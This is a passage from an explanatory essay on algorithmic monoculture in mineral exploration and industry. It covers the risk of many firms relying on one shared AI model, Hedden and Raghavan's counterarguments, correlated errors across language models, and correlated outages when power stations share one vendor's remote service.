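All ten companies are unlikely to keep using the 30% model. A company that leaves has a chance of finding the deposit alone when the model fails, and its average share rises from 3.0% to 14.6%. A company that leaves the 75% model on its own does worse, so all ten stay, even though each would do better if they all went back to their own methods. The 75% model spreads because the first company to adopt it gets an average share of 33% while the others still use their own methods.

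If the companies instead search ten separate districts with one deposit each, even the 30% model raises the average number of discoveries from two to three. But if the model works either in all the districts or in none, the chance that nobody finds anything rises from 11% to 70%. A government that badly needs one new copper mine might prefer the ten separate methods.

### Whether variety will survive

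Raghavan has since argued that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) object that separate decision-makers rarely make independent errors. Suppose all the geologists in the one-deposit example learned the same theory, and every method fails in the half of such districts where that theory is wrong. If each method is right 40% of the time in the other half, each still succeeds 20% of the time overall. But the chance that at least one company finds the deposit falls from 89% to 50%, and the 75% model becomes the better choice for everyone.

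They also expect market forces to limit the damage, because a firm can profit from information its rivals lack, as the company that abandons the 30% model does. They cite a proof that firms choosing freely between shared and independent rankings achieve at least half of the best possible total. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) similarly concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it studies. The worst case, a loss of half, would still be large for an industry that makes about 45 discoveries a year.

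A single model can also combine many opinions. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms hiring from 1,000 candidates. The firms made the best hires when they shared one ranking that averaged all their estimates. Separate rankings did slightly worse, and an ordinary shared ranking did worse still. Explorers would have to pool their data or maps to do this, and they have commercial reasons not to.

Perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture, according to Hedden and Raghavan, is that it may discourage people from trying options that look unpromising. If every mining company uses a model that wrongly gives one kind of ground a low score, nobody drills there, so no results correct the model. Developers could program the model to pick such ground occasionally, as the cooling controller did with about 5% of its settings. But each hole costs $1 million, so few companies would volunteer to pay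 for the experiment.

Proprietary data should keep large companies' models somewhat different from one another. BHP's geologists can search more than 4 million drill cores and 9,000 geophysical surveys through one portal, and BHP's Mikko Tepponen says mining companies tend to be protective of their intellectual property. KoBold, Earth AI and Terra AI also use different methods. Their models may still share some errors, but probably fewer than ten copies of one model would.

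Small explorers have less data of their own. MetalCore draws on more than 4.1 million public records from 37 government sources in Canada, the United States and Mexico. A competing product for the same region would probably use many of the same records, so the two could share the same sampling gaps even if their algorithms differ. Tepponen wants companies to collaborate more on data, which could improve each model's accuracy but also make the models more similar.

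Buying from different vendors may not help much with language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the more accurate ones make similar mistakes. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites experiments in which language models kept making similar choices even when differing would have earned them more, whereas people learned to differ. If companies let such models choose their targets, the market forces that Hedden and Raghavan describe may work less well. In the 2026 paper's simulated freight market, the models agreed strongly on the first day, but whether the agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions. Prices and ratings in that market respond to what the models do, while explorers get their feedback from drilling, which takes months.

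### Going back

An industry that has adopted one model may become unable to find out that the model is wrong. A fair trial compares the model with a team using conventional methods, and eventually there may be no such teams left. New drill results will come mostly from ground the model ranks highly, and developers will train its next version on them. Professional rules could reinforce this dependence. Under Canadian policy, people who sign mineral estimates should use methods consistent with standard industry practice, so once most companies use a model, its popularity becomes a reason to accept it, even if no one has shown that it is accurate.

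ISACA warns that models run by outside vendors create dependencies that are hard to audit, and that heavy reliance on AI can erode the skills and manual procedures a plant needs when its systems fail. A company whose staff have lost a skill can hire people from its competitors, unless the competitors' staff have lost it too.

Sites that share a system also lose it at the same time. Suppose ten power stations each lose their own control system on one day in 100. If these failures are independent, all ten will practically never fail on the same day. The stations then switch to one vendor's remote service, which fails on one day in 1,000. Each station now has a tenth as many failures, but all ten fail together about once every 2.7 years. A grid with only enough spare capacity to replace one or two stations could then black out, even though each station fails less often than before. A local fallback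 at each station would prevent this if it does not depend on the same vendor and staff still practise using it.
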